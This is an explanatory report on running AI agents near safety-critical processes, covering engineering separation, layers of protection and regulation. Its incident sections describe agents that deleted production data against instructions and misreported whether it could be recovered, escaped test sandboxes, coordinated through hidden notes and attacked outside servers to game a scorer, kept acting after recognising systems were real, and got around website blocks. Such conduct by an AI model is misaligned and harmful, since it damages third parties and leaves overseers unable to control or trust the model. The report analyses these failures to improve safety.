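# AI agents near safety-critical processes: permission, limits and supervision where separation is not guaranteed

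## What does formal separation guarantee, and what is lost without it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A safety-critical process is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off a service on which lives depend. Examples include running a chemical reactor, controlling an airliner's flight and treating a town's water. AI agents can affect such processes through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists uses of AI in OT, from maintenance forecasts to advice for control-room staff.

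Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to run components that nobody fully trusted near components that must not fail. Their classic answer is formal separation, a design backed by evidence that a failure in one part cannot cause a failure in another. With separation, the reliability of the untrusted part hardly matters to safety, because its errors cannot reach anything dangerous. Without it, safety depends partly on the agent's own behaviour and partly on other safeguards, such as operating limits, a simpler controller that can take over, checks on planned actions, human supervision or automatic monitoring.

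For example, an agent might adjust the heating of a vessel in a small chemical plant. If the contents get too hot, an alarm calls the operator, who can cut the heat by hand. If the temperature still reaches 180 °C, a shutdown system turns off the heater. A shutdown system is independent equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when the process passes a limit. This one has its own thermometer and its own switch on the heater. The difficulty is determining whether a given plant's shutdown system really is independent.

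### Four kinds of separation

In older digital aircraft, each function, such as the autopilot or the cockpit displays, ran on its own computer. Faults stayed where they arose because the functions shared so little. Newer designs put several functions on one machine, where a faulty program could take too much processor time, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to its actuators. ARINC 653, an avionics standard first published in 1996, addresses this by giving each application a partition with its own memory space and a fixed slot of processor time.

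Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, proposed a "Gold Standard" for what partitioning should guarantee. A shared machine should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines. This requires both spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning means that software in one partition cannot change another's code or private data, or command its private devices. Temporal partitioning means that it cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how often, how promptly and for how long that partition gets access.

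Spatial separation usually relies on a memory management unit, hardware that checks or translates every memory address against tables controlled by a small core of the operating system. A stray write then fails before it reaches another program's data. According to Rushby, such a write caused the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

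Partitioning does not protect against failure of the processor itself, for which designers need duplicate hardware. *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan, 2008) warns that ordinary hardware features can break the partitioning constraints. These features include interrupts and direct memory access, which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. The most important limit for an agent is that functions in separate partitions seldom work in complete isolation, as Rushby himself conceded. He offered a simpler form of his benchmark, in which software in one partition must be wholly unaffected by software in the others, but said it needs qualifying for this reason. Partitions exchange data on purpose, so if the agent's partition is allowed to send a heating target to the controller's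 partition, partitioning will not stop it from sending a disastrous one.

Carmakers use a different notion, which their safety standard, ISO 26262, calls freedom from interference. TASKING's *Freedom from Interference* (2021), a software vendor's white paper, quotes the definition as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard's vocabulary volume, defines a cascading failure as one in which an element's failure causes another element to fail. It distinguishes this from common-cause failure, in which a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail.

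ISO illustrates common-mode failure with two temperature sensors. A system compares them and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift together, the difference stays small and the error goes undetected. Freedom from interference, the automotive guarantee, would not rule this out, because neither sensor disturbed the other. It rules out one element causing another to fail, but not something else causing both to fail.

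Haworth (2017) raised a sharper doubt about the wording in *A question about ISO26262*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list. The definition concerns one failure causing another, and "failure" there means losing the ability to perform a function, so a component that disturbs its neighbour while still doing its own job would seem to fall outside it. Drew (2017) replied in the same thread that anyone who would excuse such a component on those grounds has worse problems than the standard's wording. That is surely right about brake controllers, but it is less reassuring about agents, because completing the assigned task while damaging a neighbouring system is a natural way for them to go wrong.

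Process plants separate the shutdown system from the ordinary controls. The 2003 edition of their standard, IEC 61511, required designers to make the ordinary control system separate and independent to the extent that it does not compromise the shutdown system. (A 2016 edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), has replaced that text.) Under a note in the 2003 edition, adequate independence for equipment that carries both safety and other functions means that neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. An agent with engineering tools would have that programming access.

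Formal separation guarantees that the shutdown system still acts, however the ordinary controls fail. It does not prevent those controls from failing more often. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that failures in control systems with no safety role can increase how often the safety system has to act, and so the overall chance that it fails when needed.

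How much separation a plant has is a matter of degree, as The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) makes plain. The association, an industry group, described a range of designs:

- In an air-gapped plant the shutdown system has its own logic solver (the computer that decides whether to trip), its own network and its own engineering workstation.
- An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between the two logic solvers.
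- An integrated plant puts both systems on a common network, and sometimes gives them a common workstation as well.
- In a common design, one logic solver runs both the ordinary controls and the shutdown functions.

In 2017 the association found that integrated systems were becoming more prevalent, while common systems were still few. It noted that vendors can obtain third-party certification for every design on the list, but judged independence harder to demonstrate when both sets of code run in the same controller. An agent that tunes the heating has no path to the 180 °C setting in the air-gapped version of the heated vessel. In the integrated version with one workstation, an access control separates the agent from that setting, and the association describes this control as a guard against inadvertent changes.

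The last kind is a one-way network link. In its strictest form, the plant's side has only a transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no command can travel back over the link, whatever the software does. CISA recommends this pattern for data that leaves the plant for business networks, and more generally prefers that the plant push data out, so that an AI system needs no lasting access inward. For an agent that only analyses data, the guarantee is about as strong as any in this field, and it is easy to understand. However, it covers only that link, and not a second cable, a maintenance modem or a person who acts on the agent's report.

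### How an agent can still reach the process

Each of these methods defines a boundary and offers a guarantee about what crosses it. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a white paper from the British standards body BSI, says that engineers should stop assuming, among other things, that a security boundary is perfect. It argues that every software-based system depends on other systems outside its designers' control, and that designers tend to focus on the risks they can see and neglect the interfaces. For an agent, five routes across the boundary deserve attention.

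Shared credentials are the most mundane way to lose separation. BSI describes staff who share logins and access cards for convenience. An agent that works under an engineer's account can open whatever the engineer can open, and on an integrated plant that may include the shutdown system's configuration. The agent gets this access because someone gave it the account, not because a technical barrier failed.

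Perfectly separate computers can still affect each other through their actuators, because the physical process connects them. In Rushby's airliner example, the autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch on different computers, but a change in speed affects height and vice versa. Both computers were working, yet an engineer he quotes complained that the autothrottle's speed control constantly upset the autopilot's flight path control and the reverse, especially in turbulence. In the plant, an agent that manages cooling water for a neighbouring unit might leave the vessel short of cooling water without touching the vessel's controls.

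Two layers may rely on the same sensor. If the heating control and the shutdown system read the same thermometer, and the agent calibrates it to read too low, the controller overheats the vessel and the shutdown system does not detect it. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 calls for additional analysis before designers share a device this way, because the failure creates the need for a shutdown and may leave the shutdown system unable to respond.

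Rushby warned that a shared data bus can make functions on separate processors vulnerable, even though nobody would expect them to fail together. An agent that sends thousands of queries a minute over a shared network could delay an alarm message, even if none of the queries contained a forbidden command. People also add connections that never appear in the network drawings. BSI gives the example of a technician who plugs in a wireless dongle to update a device, gets called away and forgets to remove it.

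The remaining route by which an agent can affect the process is the operator's attention. Engineering separation protects this very little, because the same person usually attends to both the agent and the process. CISA warns that alarm errors generated by AI add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error. An agent behind a flawless one-way link can still fill the operator's screen with plausible but false warnings during a real alarm.

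### Five levels of authority

How many of these routes matter depends on what the operator has allowed the agent to do. The permission can stop at any of five levels:

1. Read only: the agent receives data from the process and writes reports. It can change nothing in the plant.
2. Advise: the agent recommends an action, such as lowering the heating by two degrees, and a person decides whether to do it and does it with the plant's own controls.
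3. Act after approval: the agent prepares the command itself and sends it once a person has agreed.
4. Act within limits: the agent sends commands without asking, but only inside a band that the plant's engineers have fixed and that equipment outside the agent enforces.
5. Act alone: neither a person's consent nor an enforced limit stands between the agent's decision and the heater.

A one-way link out of the plant can enforce the first two levels physically. From the approval level upwards, the agent needs some path to the heating controls, so the operator has given up its separation from the heater and can protect only its separation from the alarm and the shutdown system. The levels describe what the agent is permitted to do, and its account may allow more. If an agent is told only to read but runs on an account that can also write, it is read-only by policy alone, and the plant's safety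 analysis should treat it as able to write.

### The arithmetic of the heated vessel

Process engineers rarely rely on one safeguard. They arrange layers of protection, so that an accident needs several failures in a row: first the ordinary controls, then an alarm with an operator's response, then a shutdown system, then relief valves and emergency plans. The heated vessel has a short version of this stack. Suppose that overheating starts 0.1 times a year, that the operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and that the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 when the temperature reaches 180 °C. Then the expected number of accidents is

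0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in ten thousand years of operation.

These inputs are close to the limits in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511. Designers must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. When such a system serves as a protective layer, they must assume it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. A shutdown system that fails 1 time in 100 is on the border between the lowest and second-lowest of the standard's four reliability grades.

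An engineer can multiply the unconditional probabilities only if the layers are independent. Otherwise, the second factor must be the chance that the operator misses the alarm *given that the vessel is overheating*, and the third must be the chance that the shutdown system fails *given both of those events*. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the automotive standard, defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the simple product of their separate probabilities. These include cascading and common-cause failures.

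If an agent that causes the overheating can also affect the layers above it, the failures are dependent. The rows below assume the worst case, in which the agent defeats every layer it can reach whenever it causes overheating.

| Situation | Overheating per year | Alarm missed | Shutdown fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers independent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Agent can also silence the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
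| Agent can also silence the alarm and disable the shutdown system | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent reaches neither layer, but overheats the vessel ten times as often | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The risk is a thousand times higher in the third row than in the first, rising from one accident every ten thousand years to one every ten, though each piece of equipment is as reliable as before. The last row shows the limit of separation that HSE's guidance points to. Even when the alarm and the shutdown system are perfectly separated from the agent, a clumsy agent reduces safety as much as a well-behaved one that can silence the alarm.

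One may object that no realistic agent defeats every layer every time. True enough, but rare coincidences are sufficient. Let *c* be the fraction of overheating episodes in which the fault that heats the vessel also disables both the alarm and the shutdown system, and let the layers be independent in all the others. The accident rate is then

0.1 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001).

If *c* is 1 in 100, the rate is about 0.0011 a year, eleven times the original figure. If *c* is 1 in 1,000, the rate still doubles. For the original figure to be roughly correct, the operator needs grounds for believing that *c* is well below 1 in 1,000. Experience on the vessel cannot provide them, because at one overheating every ten years, a thousand episodes would take ten thousand years. Simulation can produce episodes faster, but it covers only the routes that someone thought to simulate. Formal separation is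 worthwhile here because the design itself provides the grounds: no path exists by which one fault could do all three things.

Some plants have this kind of dependence before an agent is installed. If the alarm runs on the same control system as the heater, one crash of that system can start the overheating and keep the alarm silent. A technician who miscalibrates every thermometer on the vessel can also cause both failures.

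### Why operators forgo separation

Separation takes resources to build and to prove. Rushby notes that each separate computer in an aircraft has to be bought, installed, powered, cooled and maintained, and that it takes up space and adds weight. Critical functions multiply these demands because they need spare copies, sometimes four or more for primary flight control. A large airliner of the time could carry as many as 50 processors among its major functions, and a single faulty one might prevent take-off. *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*, a note on car electronics from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the required analysis of dependent failures as resource-intensive but essential to the evidence for separation.

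Cheaper hardware weakens this argument, and Rushby considered whether it might justify keeping every function on its own computer. He answered that separation also has safety drawbacks. The autothrottle and autopilot were badly coordinated, which led designers to add modes and submodes. Rushby attributed part of pilots' confusion about the automation, which had contributed to fatal crashes, to that artificial division. The vessel has a mild version of the problem. An agent that receives no data from the shutdown system may steer the temperature close to 180 °C without knowing how little margin is left. A one-way feed from the shutdown system would be a modest remedy, giving the agent the missing information without opening a path from the agent back to the shutdown system.

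The 61508 Association found that legacy shutdown systems were typically air-gapped, so an old plant may have better separation than a new one. But CISA notes that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing capacity, so adding an agent means adding adapters and new connections, each a possible path across the separation. BSI observes that large, older sites may also have an incomplete register of their automation equipment and poor records of how the parts interact. The separation may well exist at such a site, but without an accurate drawing of the connections, the owner cannot produce the evidence that would make it formal.

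Another reason for giving up separation is that some tasks need access. An agent cannot adjust the heating from behind a link that carries data only outwards. This is the strongest reason, but operators can easily apply it too broadly. Adjusting the heater requires a path to the heater's controls, but not to the alarm settings or the shutdown logic. A plant that grants access to all three because they share a workstation has given up its most valuable separation for convenience. Only a few jobs, such as finding a fault in the shutdown program itself, need access to the shutdown logic.

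In aviation, as Rushby explains, functions that share resources without separation must all meet the assurance level of the most critical one, because any of them might cause it to fail. For flight software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, that is the top level of the certification guidelines. Applied to the vessel, the rule would require the same evidence for an agent on the shared workstation as for the shutdown system. CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. An operator who can neither separate the agent nor certify it to that level must find another way to keep *c* small.

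## What happened when agents reached live systems thought to be protected?

An operator without formal separation has to rely on another barrier, such as an instruction, a restricted account or a test environment with no internet connection. Between July 2025 and September 2026, several incidents became known in which an AI agent acted on a live system that people had thought it could not or would not touch. No human attacker directed any of these agents. The incidents affected databases, cloud services and websites but did not disturb any physical process, so they apply to the heated vessel only by analogy. However, the agents' developers, and in one case outside investigators, have described in detail what some of the agents did when they met a barrier.

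### Agents with access to production systems

Replit's coding agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, during a 12-day experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, the agent deleted the data in his live production database. A code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, was supposed to prevent this. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent admitting that it had violated explicit instructions. Since the deletion succeeded, the agent's access must have allowed it, so the freeze was protection by policy alone, like a read-only rule on an account that can write.

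According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand. For a plant, this wrong answer may be more worrying than the deletion, because an operator who asks the agent how bad the damage is may also be misinformed when accuracy matters most. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause. In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, neither of which depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

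Amazon disputes what part AI played in a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. According to The Standard's summary of a *Financial Times* report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving AI tools. In a post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false, while The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

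Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that setting, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with that role. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, and Amazon's post does not address why the agent would choose deletion over a smaller repair. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent.

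### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet connection and no permitted channel to other agents. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off the safeguards that customers' versions have because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

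The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet to fetch them. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this store and got out through it. They also used it to leave one another notes. The agents therefore bypassed both the barrier between them and the internet and the barrier between one another through a single component. In ISO's vocabulary, this would be a common-cause failure, with the cause being a group of agents looking for a way through.

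The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material about their tasks there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

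OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining part of what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands launched, used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information.

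The agents were trying to get a good score. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had found those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents remarked in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and carried on anyway, while others refused to take part.

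OpenAI could have stopped the runs earlier, as the dates in its two accounts make clear:

- Around 26 May agents first reached the internet through the package service. An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw the forbidden internet access too.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
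- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start shutting the ExploitGym runs down. A day later it connected them with the intrusion that Hugging Face had already announced.

The June alert matters most for anyone who runs a plant. Two weeks before an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server, the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly described what was happening, but the run continued. In the calculation for the vessel, this counts as a missed alarm, even though the alarm sounded and somebody read it.

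OpenAI reports that its production set-up can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. Both figures may overstate how well the safeguards work, because the first comes from preliminary experiments and the second from a test done after the intrusion, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

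### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, in six of which agents had broken into the live systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The agent was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could get online without bypassing any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

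The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released versions, though they kept their safety training. Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, in four runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the agent took credentials from the company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

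Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

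Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's disposition to act as its developers intend). That is fair for the beginning of each run, when the agent was working from false information its own developers had supplied. It is harder to accept for the later part of the Opus runs, after the agent understood where it was. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

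### Agents that already had internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Scientific American points out that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so isolation had not failed. AISI relied on the agents to stay within the scope of the test. In 10 of 122 runs they did not, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running with its misuse filters off, took the other two.

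Some agents sent malicious files to real people or planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. Others left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. One agent targeted a maintainer, who rejected its code. In a post quoting AISI's technical paper, the software developer Simon Willison reports the institute's own assessment that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no real-world harm (Willison, 2026). AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

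On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending consulted a public website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks, opened non-public files and, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports, wrote files to an internal server.

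OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it has found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That judgement may be premature, because when TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* appeared, it was still not public how the agent got in or what it wrote to the server.

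This test had the task closest to everyday use, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. The blocks belonged to an organisation that had not deployed the agent and did not know it was there. A plant that uses no agents could encounter one in the same way if any of its systems can be reached from the internet.

### Assumed and verified isolation

People who rely on a design document, a setting or a partner's word are only assuming that the agent is isolated. To verify the isolation, someone has to try to reach the off-limits systems from the environment where the agent will run, and fail. They have to repeat this test whenever the system changes.

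Anthropic and Irregular had assumed that the test machines were isolated from the internet. Trying to open an outside website from those machines would probably have exposed the mistake in a minute, and Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. An engineer can check the heated vessel's protection just as easily before the agent starts work, by logging in with the agent's account, trying to change the 180 °C setting and confirming that the system refuses.

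OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Such a test, like a simulation, covers only the routes that the testers think of. The repairs in early July closed only the routes that agents had already used, and agents found another within a day of the restart. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack the boundaries continuously. That should widen the range of routes tried, but it cannot show that no route is left. The protection from a one-way link out of the plant does not depend on testers thinking of every route.

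### Permission, configuration and scope

The causes are easier to separate by asking what would have prevented each incident. Narrower permissions would have kept the Replit agent from deleting production data and, if the *Financial Times* report is correct, Kiro from deleting the environment. Correct configuration would have kept Anthropic's agents off the internet. These categories overlap, because the misconfiguration at AWS was excess permission, and Replit's agent both had too much access and broke an explicit instruction.

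The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases gained access that nobody had granted them, even by accident. They had permission to download packages or read a public website, but they went beyond it in pursuing their tasks. AISI's agents had been given internet access, but not for the purposes they used it for. Such conduct can be a control incident, which is a significant action that nobody told the agent to take and that violates the limits on its task or human oversight.

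A plant owner can check for excess permissions and misconfiguration before switching the agent on, and any corrections last until somebody changes the system. An agent that goes beyond its task is a different problem, because calculations of the protection provided by layered safeguards treat each layer's failure as random. In the Medicare case, however, the agent looked for another route after it was refused. A safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 against random faults may fail far more often against an agent that keeps trying.

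Numbers make this worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With 1,200 independent attempts, one for each agent on the message board, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70.

The attempts at OpenAI were not even independent, because an agent that found a way through could post it for the others.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

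These incidents do not show how likely an agent is to break out when a product is in normal use. AISI's rate was 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, and Anthropic's was six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of more than 1,900, probably mostly because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed ones, in a single evaluation where every agent had internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a large collection of different tests.

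The tests also tend to overstate the danger of deployed agents. Their developers had deliberately removed safeguards, and most of the tasks were exercises in breaking into computers, which a heating agent would never be given. The cases at Replit and AWS involve tools in ordinary use, but calculating how often those agents cause damage would require knowing how many jobs they finished without it.

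There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers can miss incidents they don't look for. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the wider review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Other developers may hold similar records that nobody has searched. The vessel's owner therefore cannot take a value for *c* from these cases, but they do show that assuming zero would be a mistake for an agent with a software path to the alarm or shutdown system.

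### How long the agents went unnoticed

Quiet access can go unnoticed for much longer than a deleted database or an interrupted service, as the 2026 cases show. The starting date for the Hugging Face intrusion comes from the company's own chronology, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Incident | First activity | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
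| Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 4 days; 11 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI, by 5 August at the latest | 11 days at most |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August; the Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 54 days; 84 days |

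Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by itself. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to a public mailbox, and five more days passed before the agency that runs the portal told the country's cyber security authority. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

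A disabled shutdown system might go unnoticed for 54 days, unlike an overheating vessel, because the system does not act until the temperature reaches 180 °C. Suppose an agent switches it off by mistake and nobody notices for those 54 days, which is how long OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. At 0.1 overheatings a year, the vessel would overheat about 0.015 times on average in that period. The operator still misses the alarm 1 time in 10, so the chance of an accident is about 0.0015. With every layer working, it would take 15 years to reach the same chance of an accident.

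## What do regulators and safety standards allow?

For most plants, no regulator decides whether an agent may adjust a process setting, such as the heating in the vessel example. Government agencies have published advice, nuclear and aviation regulators are working out how to assess AI, and the European Union has a law that will cover some safety equipment. These regimes neither give general permission for AI agents near dangerous processes nor ban them outright. They differ in who decides, how much authority an agent may have, which safeguards it needs and whether anyone can enforce these requirements.

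### Who decides, and what binds them

The advice that applies most directly to a process vessel is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and its partner agencies. CISA states that the guidance is voluntary, creates no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. The plant's owner can therefore decide whether to follow it, but must comply with safety law either way.

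In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from five countries published advice specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It deals mainly with agents that use large language models. It covers ordinary IT systems and refers readers to CISA's principles for governance in OT. However, its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure, and an agent on a plant's business network can still affect the plant.

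Nuclear operators have to convince a regulator that they adequately control their risks. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) describes how the Canadian, British and American regulators think about AI, but the regulators state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Each regulator makes its own assessment, so one can refuse an AI system that another has accepted.

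The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides what is allowed in European aviation. Its concept papers describe the evidence it may expect from applicants but do not guarantee approval. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the first text as a proposal.

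The EU's AI Act is binding law across many industries, but its duties for "high-risk" systems do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

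| Regime | Who decides | Authority open to an agent | Main safeguards | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in OT (2025) | Plant owner | Advice; control with points where a person steps in; no safety decisions by language models | Data pushed out of the plant; a way back to ordinary or manual control | No |
| Agents in IT (2026) | System owner | Low-risk tasks; human approval for high-impact actions | Minimum access, gradual expansion, reversible actions | No |
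| Nuclear principles (2024) | National regulator, on the operator's evidence | No fixed ceiling, but high-consequence uses may be very hard to justify | Conventional systems that limit or back up the AI | Not the principles; the existing licensing rules do bind |
| European aviation | EASA, on the applicant's evidence | Assistance and supervised action; initially no machine learning in the most critical items | Evidence of performance; human override | Existing rules do; the AI specifications were a proposal |
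| EU AI Act | Maker, with outside assessment for some products | No fixed ceiling | Risk management, logging, human oversight | Yes, from the dates above |

### How much authority an agent may have

CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. This rules out using such an agent as the vessel's shutdown system, or letting it decide whether 175 °C is high enough to cut the heat. The advice is less clear about ordinary adjustments. Raising the temperature by two degrees is routine control at 120 °C, but at 178 °C it amounts to deciding to trip the shutdown system. CISA does not define "safety decision", so the owner has to set the temperature at which routine control ends.

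The advice warns against some uses of AI in control, not all. CISA arranges its examples by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that divides a plant's computers into layers, from sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or classify, typically work in the layers that run the plant. Some modern controllers run small predictive models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically sit in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language model that adjusts the heater would therefore be well outside the pattern CISA describes.

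CISA asks operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But for systems that do actively update control logic, the program that runs the equipment, it recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as points at which a person can intervene. It also suggests passing an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Of the five levels of authority described earlier, reading, advising and acting after approval all fit this advice. Acting within limits seems acceptable if reaching a limit brings in a person, but acting alone is hard to reconcile with the advice.

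The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. An agent may act without asking within a low-risk task. Taken literally, this advice rules out using an agent on the vessel's heater, even one that needs approval for every change, because an approved adjustment can still be wrong and injure people.

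A task that looks low-risk can still affect safety. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that does not act on the reactor directly, but analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips unnecessarily more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended. The same could happen at the chemical plant if an agent that schedules maintenance postponed work on the heating controls and the vessel began to overheat ten times as often.

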